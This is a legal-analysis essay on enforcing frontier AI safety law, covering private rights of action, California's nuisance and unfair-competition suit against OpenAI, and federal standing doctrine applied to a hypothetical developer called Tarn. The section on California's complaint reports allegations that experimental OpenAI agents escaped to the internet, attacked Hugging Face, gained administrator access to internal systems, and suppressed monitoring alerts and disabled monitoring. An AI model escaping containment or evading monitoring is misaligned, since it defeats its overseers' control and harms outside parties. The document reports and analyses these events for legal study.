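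Secrecy is a more serious problem for AI than for most industries. A lawsuit about Tarn's biological weapons test might reveal which questions draw dangerous answers from the model. Judges can restrict who sees such evidence, as they do with trade secrets, but they can't undo a leak. A claimant who only wants to prove that the test never took place needs to see much less. The contract with the outside laboratory, or the lack of one, might be enough.

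The legal scholars Harold Krent and Ethan Shenkman point out that voters can remove a public official who enforces the law badly, but not a private claimant. This accountability matters most when a law covers more than legislators intended. Under the superintelligence ban's broad wording on deception, for example, a private claimant might sue over a poker program that bluffs, a case a sensible prosecutor would ignore. Landes and Posner defend official discretion on this ground, but concede that a government can misuse it by enforcing tax laws more harshly against its opponents. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more broadly that an executive that refuses to carry out a statute, even on the president's instructions, violates the separation of powers.

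Private enforcement could also lead to nuisance suits. A rival with a weak claim could sue Tarn just before a release, and Tarn might pay to settle. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has opposed private rights of action in privacy laws partly because of such suits. Making losers pay the winner's costs would discourage weak claims, but not suits over a clear breach that did no harm. Barring damages would help too, although Stephenson notes that a claimant could still threaten to sue and then settle in exchange for a payment to a cause it favours.

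### The case against it

Regulated companies can influence the officials who police them. In a study Stephenson cites, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was less likely to take enforcement action against nuclear power companies that spent more on lobbying. Nuclear power is a close comparison for frontier AI because both have a few large companies and a risk of rare but very large accidents. Another study found that the Federal Trade Commission brought fewer antitrust cases against companies in the districts of the members of Congress who oversaw the agency. Both studies undermine the assumption that public enforcers simply follow the public interest, though they don't show that private claimants would have chosen better cases.

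Public enforcers also lack staff. Private claimants fund their own cases, which can free officials for cases that need government powers. Landes and Posner reply that a small budget may be deliberate. The Internal Revenue Service repeatedly told Congress that extra enforcement money would raise far more in taxes than it cost, but Congress still refused. Landes and Posner's theory is that this refusal prevents over-enforcement. Stephenson answers that legislatures often lack money, and that underfunding a law attracts less attention than repealing it. He also points out that companies have less reason to lobby for a smaller enforcement budget if private claimants can sue anyway.

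Political pressure is harder to fix with more money. An official who fears the president, or who wants Tarn's support at the next election, won't sue however many lawyers he has. A private claimant can bring the case instead, or embarrass him into bringing it. But she would still need evidence, which she might not find without an official investigation.

Civil liberties groups have generally been more willing to trust private claimants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) both support private rights of action in privacy law, and the ACLU used one in Illinois to sue the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Those laws protect identifiable people whose data a company has taken, so a private claim is more natural there than it would be over Tarn's test. AI safety organisations have been more willing to accept public enforcement. Encode co-sponsored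 SB 53, which lets only the attorney general seek the penalty, though Encode may simply have supported what could pass.

Government and private enforcement may also be less separate than the debate suggests. *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts* examined more than 80 tribunals inside government agencies and found that agencies rarely enforce the law there on their own. A private person can take part in an agency's case without having the right to start a lawsuit.

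### A government gatekeeper for private suits

Stephenson proposed that Congress let the responsible agency decide when private suits are useful. The agency would allow or bar them by regulation, after public comment, and a court could strike down an arbitrary decision. An agency knows its caseload and can see whether private suits would help or get in the way. Stephenson knew of no case in which Congress had tried this.

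Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be the natural official to decide which private suits can proceed. She might allow suits over a missing framework or audit, where a judge needs only to check whether a document exists, and bar suits over whether a test was good enough. That would avoid most of the problems of expertise and secrecy, but she would still have to decide whether to treat Tarn's skipped test as a missing document or a technical dispute.

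An agency under the industry's influence could block the private suits that might make up for its neglect. Stephenson recognises this, and also the opposite danger of an overzealous agency that invites too many suits. He suggests that Congress could choose the default. If private suits were barred until the agency allowed them, an Under Secretary could block them by doing nothing. If they were allowed by default, she would have to publish her reasons for barring them and defend those reasons in court. Allowing suits by default is better for frontier AI if neglect is the greater danger, but Congress would have to limit them from the start to breaches that a court can judge without exposing dangerous information.

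## What can a state attorney general achieve in court?

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the state's case against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the company it controls (OpenAI Group PBC), and up to 100 others whom the state may name later. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, but the case shows what a state attorney general can attempt without relying on a frontier AI statute.

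### What California alleges

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hundreds of agents coordinated the attack. OpenAI claims it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

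Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could hack, removed their safeguards for testing, and put them in an environment with exploitable flaws. He also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. OpenAI's knowledge is central to the case because a court is less likely to blame a company for an accident nobody could have foreseen.

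The state also alleges that agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that a swarm of them gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but this may be misleading. International Business Times UK points out that OpenAI's 80 reports of lost control are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

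The figure is still valuable. It is higher than any that OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Bonta's investigation had therefore given the public new information before a judge heard any arguments.

California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A lawsuit gives Attorney General Rob Bonta stronger tools, since his lawyers can question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask the judge to punish the company if it withholds documents. OpenAI can resist those demands too, but it has to give the judge its reasons.

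*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But a company can't usually escape liability by showing that its competitors did the same thing. OpenAI's objection is a better argument for industry-wide rules than a defence to this case.

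The repairs are more likely to help OpenAI, because a judge may see little reason to order a company to do what it has already done. Bonta answers that the problems continued. According to the Associated Press, he alleges that OpenAI disclosed in early October, months after the attack, that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

### Does the case rely on SB 53?

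The cover of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the section of California's Civil Code that lets public officers stop a public nuisance, but not SB 53. Press accounts describe claims about misleading statements and unauthorised access to computers, and they do not mention SB 53 either. Bonta seeks the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation.

Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly, by citing a breach of it as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But that law also forbids unfair and fraudulent practices, so he can win without showing a breach of SB 53.

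An attorney general has reason to use older laws because they allow injunctions, which SB 53's penalty clause does not. Bonta's suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. He also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair competition and give up the profits.

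That explains why he included the older laws, but not why he left SB 53 off the cover. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law generally add to those under other statutes, so he could have asked for both. If each of 80 incidents broke SB 53, the maximum penalty under that law would be $80 million, compared with $200,000 under the Unfair Competition Law at $2,500 each.

SB 53 is probably a poor fit for these facts. A loss of control that injures nobody is not by itself a reportable incident, and the framework that a developer must follow concerns catastrophic risks, which are much more severe than the hacking of one company's servers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, but under SB 53 he would have to show that those policies were part of its published framework, which is difficult with heavily redacted documents. He may ask to add an SB 53 claim later if the evidence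 supports one.

The Unfair Competition Law fits Tarn's case better. California could argue that Tarn's public promise of an outside test was misleading and ask for an order that Tarn run the test or stop making the claim. Tarn would prefer to stop making the claim, since it could do that by deleting a sentence from its website. The law would be much less useful against a developer that had promised nothing.

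### How can testing an AI model be a public nuisance?

Traditional examples of a public nuisance are factory smoke over a town and an obstruction on a public road. A state can bring a public nuisance claim even if the defendant broke no promise. In California, the state must show that the defendant's conduct caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and that it affects a community or a considerable number of people. A court decides whether the interference is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct.

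Causation is one of the state's stronger points. In a California case, paint companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades before the suit, and other people had bought it, applied it and let it decay. An appeals court still upheld the companies' liability in 2017 for houses built before 1951, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. OpenAI's agents allegedly carried out the attack themselves during an OpenAI test, which leaves far fewer people between the company and the harm.

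It is harder to show that the harm reached the public, because breaking into Hugging Face's servers looks like a wrong against one company. Bonta argues that governments, businesses and ordinary people who use connected computers must now pay to protect themselves against AI companies' experiments. The harm would then be a present cost shared by many people, rather than a future risk. But they were already paying for protection against human hackers, so the state will need evidence of how much OpenAI's testing adds to that cost.

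The social value of the conduct is also in dispute. OpenAI could argue that laboratories have to remove a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it is, and that the public benefits from knowing. California doesn't have to deny this, because its complaint is about testing without adequate containment and monitoring, and OpenAI could have run the same tests with better protections.

Some judges distrust this use of nuisance law. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it did not want nuisance law to be used to regulate lawful products. A California judge doesn't have to follow that ruling, but may share the worry that a court would be writing safety rules for an industry under a law that never mentions it.

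The state doesn't need an injury of its own to bring either claim. Bonta sues on behalf of "the People" and alleges a wrong to the public, which he has legal authority to represent. The federal requirement of injury in fact does not bind California's courts, but private claimants there still face stricter rules than the state does. A private person can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if she lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and can sue over a public nuisance only if she suffered harm that differs in kind from everybody else's. Hugging Face could probably meet both tests, but the nurse in Fresno could meet neither.

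Bonta's standing doesn't help Hugging Face recover its losses. The suit's title lists abatement (removal of the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief, although NPR describes the suit as seeking monetary damages. A victim might get back money that OpenAI took from it, but would normally need its own lawsuit to recover the cost of cleaning up after an attack.

### What counts as one violation?

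The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 for each violation but does not define a violation, so the court has to decide what to count. The table shows how the maximum total varies with that decision. The amounts are for one defendant and would double if both the foundation and the company were liable for every violation.

| What the court counts | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
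| The Hugging Face attack as a whole | 1 | $2,500 |
| Reported losses of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Agents in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Users who received a misleading safety claim (invented number) | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

California courts have accepted very large counts of violations in deception cases. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had fined the company $1,250 for each deceptive communication, such as a brochure, so the final sum represents about 240,000 violations.

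Bonta's claim about misleading safety statements could follow that model. He would have to show how many people received the statements, and OpenAI would reply that few of its users have read a page about how it tests models. For the claim about weak containment, it is more natural to count the incident, because no user took part in the attack. The state could therefore win a very small fine for dangerous testing and a very large one for misleading safety statements.

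Even many violations don't guarantee a large penalty, since $2,500 is the maximum for each and the judge must consider factors such as how serious and persistent the misconduct was. A higher maximum would matter less than how the court counts violations. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that rate, 80 incidents counted as one violation each would bring at most $800,000.

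The injunction is therefore the more important part of California's case. It would have to be precise, because a judge can't easily punish a company for failing to be "safe". A useful order might require OpenAI to cut test machines off from the internet, keep a person on duty who can stop a run, and report every escape to the state within a day. If OpenAI broke the order, the judge could hold the company in contempt without deciding whether a new escape was also a public nuisance. The parties could also agree to such terms in a settlement and have an outside expert check compliance.

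### When a private person does the attorney general's job

OpenAI began as a charity, which gives attorneys general another source of authority over it. A charity's assets are meant to benefit the public, so usually no particular person can claim to have been wronged by their misuse, which is also the problem with Tarn's skipped test. The attorney general therefore supervises those assets, as the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* explains, citing a 1964 California Supreme Court case.

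The same 1964 case also shows why a state might not want to leave enforcement entirely to its attorney general. The court let a minority of a college's trustees sue over a change in the college's purpose, partly because an attorney general may never learn of misconduct that insiders can see. California now allows suits by a charity's directors and officers, by people with a contractual or property interest in its assets, and by anyone the attorney general authorizes. Other members of the public can only petition the attorney general, as the San Francisco Foundation did.

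Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it money, and later started a competitor, xAI, sued OpenAI in federal court in 2024. He alleged, among other things, that it had betrayed its charitable mission, and he also named California Attorney General Bonta as a defendant. Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He argued that Musk had no valid claim against him and that the Eleventh Amendment, which bars most suits against states in federal court, protected him. He also declined to take Musk's side against OpenAI.

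California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Delaware's, Kathleen Jennings, told OpenAI's board that the company's planned restructuring "is subject to review", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, and pressed it to improve safety. Bonta cleared the restructuring in 2025 after OpenAI signed a binding agreement. The agreement provides for an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

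Bonta's agreement with OpenAI shows what an attorney general can get without a trial. OpenAI needed his approval, which he exchanged for safety commitments before SB 53 took effect. But those commitments depend on his willingness to enforce them. Campaigners working with the Economic Security Project, who couldn't enforce the agreement themselves, later urged him to revisit it, citing new evidence from "a high-profile lawsuit", apparently Musk's.

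Musk's suit was heading for trial in 2026 without Bonta's support, so an attorney general's refusal to join does not necessarily end a private case. But it leaves the judge with a claimant whose interests may differ from the public's. Russell reports in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* that, shortly before the trial, OpenAI asked Bonta to investigate whether Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, were working together against it. Musk could be a self-interested competitor and still be right about OpenAI. His motives matter more when the court chooses a remedy, because a competitor would gain from an order that merely slowed OpenAI down.

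California's charity law offers a compromise that a frontier AI statute could copy. The attorney general can authorize a private person, known as a relator, to sue in the public's name while the state keeps control of the case. If Bonta lacked the staff to sue Tarn, he could let a safety group bring the case and still stop it from settling for too little or exposing dangerous test results. This would help with a shortage of lawyers, but not with an attorney general who didn't want anyone to sue.

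### Votes, money and Washington

Californians elect their attorney general, which gives the officeholder reasons to pick cases that voters will notice. In his weekly newsletter on the Sunday after he sued, Bonta told readers that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. The Hugging Face attack was famous by then. A missing biological weapons test that hurt nobody would attract less notice from voters, even if it had created a greater risk.

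Staffing is another constraint. The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, and his office has also been suing Meta and TikTok over harm to children. OpenAI can hire as many lawyers as it likes. States can share the work. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of attorneys general who jointly demanded answers about the July attack. A joint investigation lets states split the cost of technical experts, whom few states could afford for a single case.

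California also earns money from the companies it has to police. It attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which is some evidence that the state's interest in tax revenue does not determine his decisions. Asking a court to halt training would be a stronger test, because it would threaten that revenue, while requiring better monitoring would not.

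Other states have a smaller financial interest in OpenAI than California does, but their courts' orders may not reach as far. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, with claims that include public nuisance, and has asked the court to stop the alleged practices "in the State of Florida". Such an order could change a chatbot that Floridians use. It is less clear that a Florida judge could order OpenAI to change a test it runs in California. For dangers that arise during development, California may therefore have the most effective court, even though it also has the largest financial interest.

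The federal government has also tried to restrict the states. In 2025, California Attorney General Bonta opposed a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. The proposal failed that July. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

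An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a judge to block it or Congress to override it. The main test is in Colorado, where xAI and the Justice Department have both gone to court over the state's AI act, which requires companies to guard against discrimination when they use AI for important decisions such as hiring. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so if a judge barred the attorney general from doing so, nobody else could. SB 53's penalty has the same weakness, because only California's attorney general can seek it.

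Bonta's case is harder to attack in this way. The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance apply to every kind of business, so the federal government would struggle to portray them as AI regulation. Even the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause probably wouldn't preempt them. But OpenAI could still argue that an injunction prescribing, for example, how it must test models amounts to a state AI rule. That argument becomes stronger the more closely the injunction resembles a safety standard, which the state's legislature never wrote.

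## Can a person sue over an AI disaster that has not happened?

California's attorney general can sue OpenAI without showing that the company injured him, but a private person in federal court can't. Article III of the US Constitution lets federal judges decide only "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court reads as requiring the claimant to have a personal stake in the outcome. That is a problem for anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe, because they need to sue before it happens. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers answered "not so fast" when asked about this problem.

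### The federal test

The Supreme Court set out the modern test for standing in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Wildlife groups sued because the government had stopped applying the Endangered Species Act to projects it funded abroad. Two of their members had visited the habitats of threatened animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to go back, but neither had bought a ticket or set a date. The Court held that these "some day" intentions did not show an imminent injury.

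Under *Lujan*, a claimant must show an **injury in fact** that is concrete, personal, and actual or imminent. She must also show **causation**, meaning the injury is fairly traceable to what the defendant did, and **redressability**, meaning a ruling in her favour would probably prevent or repair the injury.

Suppose the nurse in Fresno sues over Tarn's skipped biological weapons test. The injury she claims is an infection she may never catch. Tarn's model would cause it only through a criminal who hasn't acted yet. An order to run the test would make her safer only if the test found something and Tarn then fixed it. She has to make a plausible case on all three points. At the start of the suit, a judge will accept her allegations of fact but not her guesses about the future.

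### How likely must the harm be?

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance statute because they expected the government to intercept their calls with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing because the harm they feared was not "certainly impending". For that harm to occur, the government would have had to target those contacts, choose this statute over its other powers, get a special court's approval, succeed in the interception, and catch the claimants' own conversations. Some claimants had flown abroad to talk in person, but the majority held that people can't gain standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm.

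In a footnote in *Clapper*, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead of requiring that the harm be "certainly impending." It cited a 2010 case in which farmers feared that bees would carry genes from a competitor's modified alfalfa into their crops, and had to pay for testing. The Court has since repeated both phrases without assigning a probability to either. If harm has a 40% chance of occurring, the risk might be substantial without the harm being certainly impending, so the outcome of a case can depend on which phrase the judge uses.

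Standing also depends on the remedy sought. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers, but had sent businesses the false reports on only 1,853 of them. The Court held that the other 6,332 could not claim damages for the risk that the bureau might have sent theirs. The nurse therefore can't demand compensation for having lived with the risk from Tarn's model, though the Court left open whether distress at knowing about a risk might count as an injury. A sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can still support an injunction.

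A federal judge in New York applied this reasoning in November 2024 to a suit by news outlets, which alleged that OpenAI had stripped copyright information from their articles before training ChatGPT on them. The outlets lacked standing to seek either damages or an injunction, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024). JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024) reports that the judge saw no "substantial risk" of ChatGPT reproducing their articles word for word, because the training data was so large that any particular article was unlikely to surface. A substantial risk is therefore harder for any one person to show when there are many possible victims.

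*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) is a serious obstacle for campaign groups. Doctors who opposed abortion challenged the relaxation of rules on an abortion drug that they neither took nor prescribed. The Supreme Court unanimously found the link between the relaxed rules and any injury to the doctors too speculative. It also held that an organisation can't gain standing by paying to study and oppose something it dislikes, which is much of what an AI safety group does.

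The Court has since been more generous to some claimants. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged federal approval of California's rules favouring electric cars. The rules' defenders argued that car makers would sell electric cars anyway. Seven justices relied on ordinary economics to hold that removing the rules would probably raise fuel sales at least a little. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, worried that the case would feed a perception that moneyed interests get relief more easily than ordinary citizens.

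In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), the Court let a candidate challenge a rule on counting postal ballots that arrive after election day, without requiring him to show that the rule might make him lose. The majority held that a candidate has a personal interest in a lawful count. *Bost* and *Diamond* both help people who have a recognisable role in the dispute. Tarn's rival could cite *Diamond* to argue that it lost sales because of Tarn's early release. The nurse has no comparable role, and neither ruling changes what she must show about the likelihood of a pandemic.

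### One chance in 200,000

The appeals court for the District of Columbia came closest to accepting her kind of claim in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed continued production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet light. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a group with nearly 500,000 members, sued. The court first ruled that the risk was too small, then reheard the case and changed its mind.

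An industry group that had joined the case put each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000. The EPA put it at 1 in 129,000. With 500,000 members, this gives

500,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5 cases

500,000 ÷ 129,000 ≈ 3.9 cases.

The court inferred that two to four members would develop cancer because of the rule, and held that this was enough for standing. (NRDC then lost on other grounds.)

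The nurse could try the same approach. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Tarn's model can seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and a 1% chance that, if it can, somebody will use it to start a pandemic. Suppose also that the skipped test would have had a 50% chance of preventing this, and that the pandemic would kill 1% of the population. All four figures are invented. The nurse's extra risk of death from the breach is then

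10% × 1% × 50% × 1% = 1 in 200,000.

Her risk of death is the same as an NRDC member's risk of a treatable cancer. But a group of 500,000 people like her would be in a very different position from NRDC.

| | Methyl bromide | Tarn's skipped test (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk to each member | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected victims among 500,000 members | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that at least one member is a victim | About 92% | 0.05% |
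| Victims if the harm occurs | A few | About 5,000 |

People get skin cancer more or less independently of one another, so a few cases among 500,000 people are nearly certain. A pandemic would kill either thousands of the AI group's members or none. NRDC could therefore say that some of its members *would* get cancer, while the AI group would have to admit a 99.95% chance that the skipped test would kill none of its members.

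It is debatable whether it should matter that an AI disaster would kill many people at once. The expected number of victims is the same as when the risks are separate, and most people would regard 5,000 deaths at once as at least as bad as 5,000 separate ones. In *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), a case about forest fires, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that a more drastic injury requires a smaller increase in probability. That principle would help plaintiffs suing over the risk of an AI catastrophe, but it is hard to reconcile with *Clapper*, in which the Supreme Court considered whether the harm would happen and made no allowance for how bad it would be.

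The Supreme Court has also restricted the use of group statistics. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged a rule that exempted small logging projects from public comment. One group had more than 700,000 members, so it was very likely that some of them would visit an affected forest. Five justices still required the group to name a member whom a particular project would harm. NRDC could have named anybody, since everyone lives under the ozone layer, and an AI group could do the same. But after *Summers*, a group can't easily rely on the 92% in the table and has to use its named member's risk of 1 in 200,000, which few judges would call substantial.

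The appeals court itself has become more cautious. In a 2007 case about tyre safety, it required the claimant to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm given that increase. The claimant was Public Citizen, a consumer group that is now suing five AI developers in California. *NRDC v. EPA* is still a useful precedent, but a claimant who relied on it alone would probably lose.

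### Whose probability?

The EPA and the industry group disagreed by a factor of only about 1.6, because both could draw on measurements of the ozone layer and records of skin cancer. The nurse has no comparable data. If three of her figures (the model's ability to help, the chance of an attack, and the share of people killed) were each off by a factor of three in either direction, her risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 7,400 to 1 in 5.4 million.

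Published estimates of the overall danger vary even more. In the California suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave 0.38%. These figures cover different outcomes across the whole industry, and none measures how much risk a single skipped test adds.

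Executives' warnings make it harder for their companies to dismiss the danger as fanciful. According to the complaint, Anthropic told prospective investors that an AI catastrophe might cause greater losses than the entire insurance industry could cover. That warning is good evidence of how large the harm could be but weak evidence of how likely it is.

### Hunt v. OpenAI

In May 2025, Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety campaigner in Hawaii, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted stronger safety measures. He had spent two years trying to get state legislators to act. In *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, he described his request as a pause that would end once OpenAI kept its own commitments, such as devoting 20% of its computing resources to safety research.

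Hunt was not the first to try this. Plaintiffs in a 2023 class action over OpenAI's use of personal data also asked for a temporary freeze on its products, citing "catastrophic risk to humanity", according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. In 2024 a California federal judge dismissed another complaint about AI's risks to humanity and reminded the claimants that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

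Hunt brought five claims under Hawaii law: public nuisance, defective design, failure to warn, negligent design, and breach of the public trust doctrine, which requires Hawaii to protect its natural resources. The harms he described included lost professional jobs, disruption to tourism, misinformation, and the misuse of Hawaiian culture.

OpenAI argued in part that the case raised a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president or that judges have no legal standard for answering. The company said in its motion, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), that the court would have to balance "competing society-wide policy interests". Hunt replied in his article that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to a president and Congress that had done nothing to regulate AI.

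OpenAI's argument has some force when a plaintiff asks a court to decide how safe ChatGPT should be. It would be much weaker if a legislature had already set the limit. A judge deciding whether Tarn ran a test the law required is interpreting a statute, which is ordinary judicial work.

The judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) for lack of standing on 17 September 2025, without deciding the political question. She emphasised words in Hunt's complaint such as "could", "may" and "potential", and called his predictions too speculative. Hunt's expertise in AI safety did not give him standing either, because knowing a lot about a danger doesn't give a person a stake in it.

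She also faulted Hunt for not showing that the risks would affect him differently from other residents. This part of the ruling is open to question, because the Supreme Court said in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) that a widely shared harm can still support standing if it is concrete, and gave a mass injury as an example. A pandemic that killed half of Hawaii's residents would injure each victim personally. But Hunt had mostly alleged damage to the state's economy and culture, and his own share of that damage is harder to identify.

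On redressability, the judge agreed with OpenAI that Hunt had not explained how removing OpenAI's products from Hawaii would solve the problem while similar companies stayed. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court's 2007 climate case, but the judge found that case different because Congress had given the claimants a procedural right to sue.

The presence of other developers needn't defeat every claim. Suppose the whole industry poses a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe and Tarn accounts for a fifth of it. If a court stopped Tarn and its competitors took over nine-tenths of its work, the risk would still fall by 1 in 5,000, which is 40 times the individual risk in *NRDC v. EPA*. But nobody knows whether the risk would fall at all, because Tarn's customers and engineers might move to a less careful company. The economic common sense that helped the fuel producers in *Diamond* would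 support that prediction. An order to run the missing test avoids most of this difficulty, because it could make Tarn's model safer without shifting its business to competitors.

The judge permanently rejected the public trust claim because that doctrine binds the state, not private companies, but let Hunt try again on his other claims. Hunt amended his complaint and asked for an injunction, and on 9 October the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports that the company repeated its arguments about injury and redressability.

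Governments can also fail this test. In April 2026 the same court dismissed a federal suit to stop Hawaii from suing fossil fuel companies. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Hawaii* (2026) explains that the court found no concrete injury because the government was trying to predict the outcome of a lawsuit nobody had filed yet. The US Attorney General would not have this problem when enforcing the FRONTIER Act against Tarn, because a breach of federal law is itself an injury to the United States.

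### Which AI disputes reach a federal judge?

A wider survey, *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026), suggests that federal courts seldom deal with AI safety. In April 2026, Yu and Hutson searched an official database for federal opinions with the words "artificial intelligence" in their first ten pages. One researcher read all 727 results and kept the 559 in which AI was central. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort most of these by subject, then checked a random 50 by hand and found close agreement.

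In 217 of the 559 opinions, AI came up only because someone had used it in the lawsuit, for example to write a filing. Of the other 342, 135 concerned intellectual property and 86 concerned consumer protection. Only 38 were mainly about harmful conduct such as negligence. The researchers had planned a category for disputes over AI safety and certification, but found no cases for it.

They compared these results with a public database of AI incidents, where 261 entries, about 26%, involved safety problems, failures or limitations of AI systems. They found no clear counterpart among the court opinions. The labels may explain some of this gap. Hunt's suit was about safety, but its claims of nuisance and defective design would fit under the label "harmful conduct".

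Yu and Hutson conclude that standing and arbitration "often disposed of claims" before a court could consider the harm. Arbitration here usually means that a company's terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a judge. The study gives no count of the cases that ended for each reason, so it can't show which is the bigger obstacle. It also leaves out state courts, cases that settled without a written opinion, and people who never sued because a lawyer told them they would lose. That last group may be the largest for catastrophic risk, but it can't be measured from court opinions.

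### People who have already suffered harm

Hugging Face, which had to deal with the damage from the July attack, could easily show an injury, and so could a bereaved family. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) follows a federal suit by the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself. The estate claims ChatGPT drove him to do it. In April 2026 a judge let the suit proceed alongside a separate state case over the mother's death, but his ruling addressed the overlap between the two cases, not standing.

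These claimants can sue only after they have been harmed, and they may not be able to get a court order to prevent further harm. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a motorist during a traffic stop. The Supreme Court held that he could seek damages but not an injunction against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that officers were likely to choke him again. OpenAI could similarly point to its repairs and argue that Hugging Face was in no special danger of another attack.

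After the worst disasters, there might be nobody left to sue. An injured company may also prefer money to a safer industry. If OpenAI paid Hugging Face's costs, the two could settle without a judge ruling on how a developer must contain its agents.

A claimant might do better to sue over a small injury that is happening now than over the risk of a disaster. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near planned nuclear plants challenged a federal cap on damages for nuclear accidents. The Supreme Court gave them standing because the plants would warm nearby lakes and release a little radiation, and because the plants probably wouldn't be built without the cap. It didn't decide whether the risk of an accident would have been enough.

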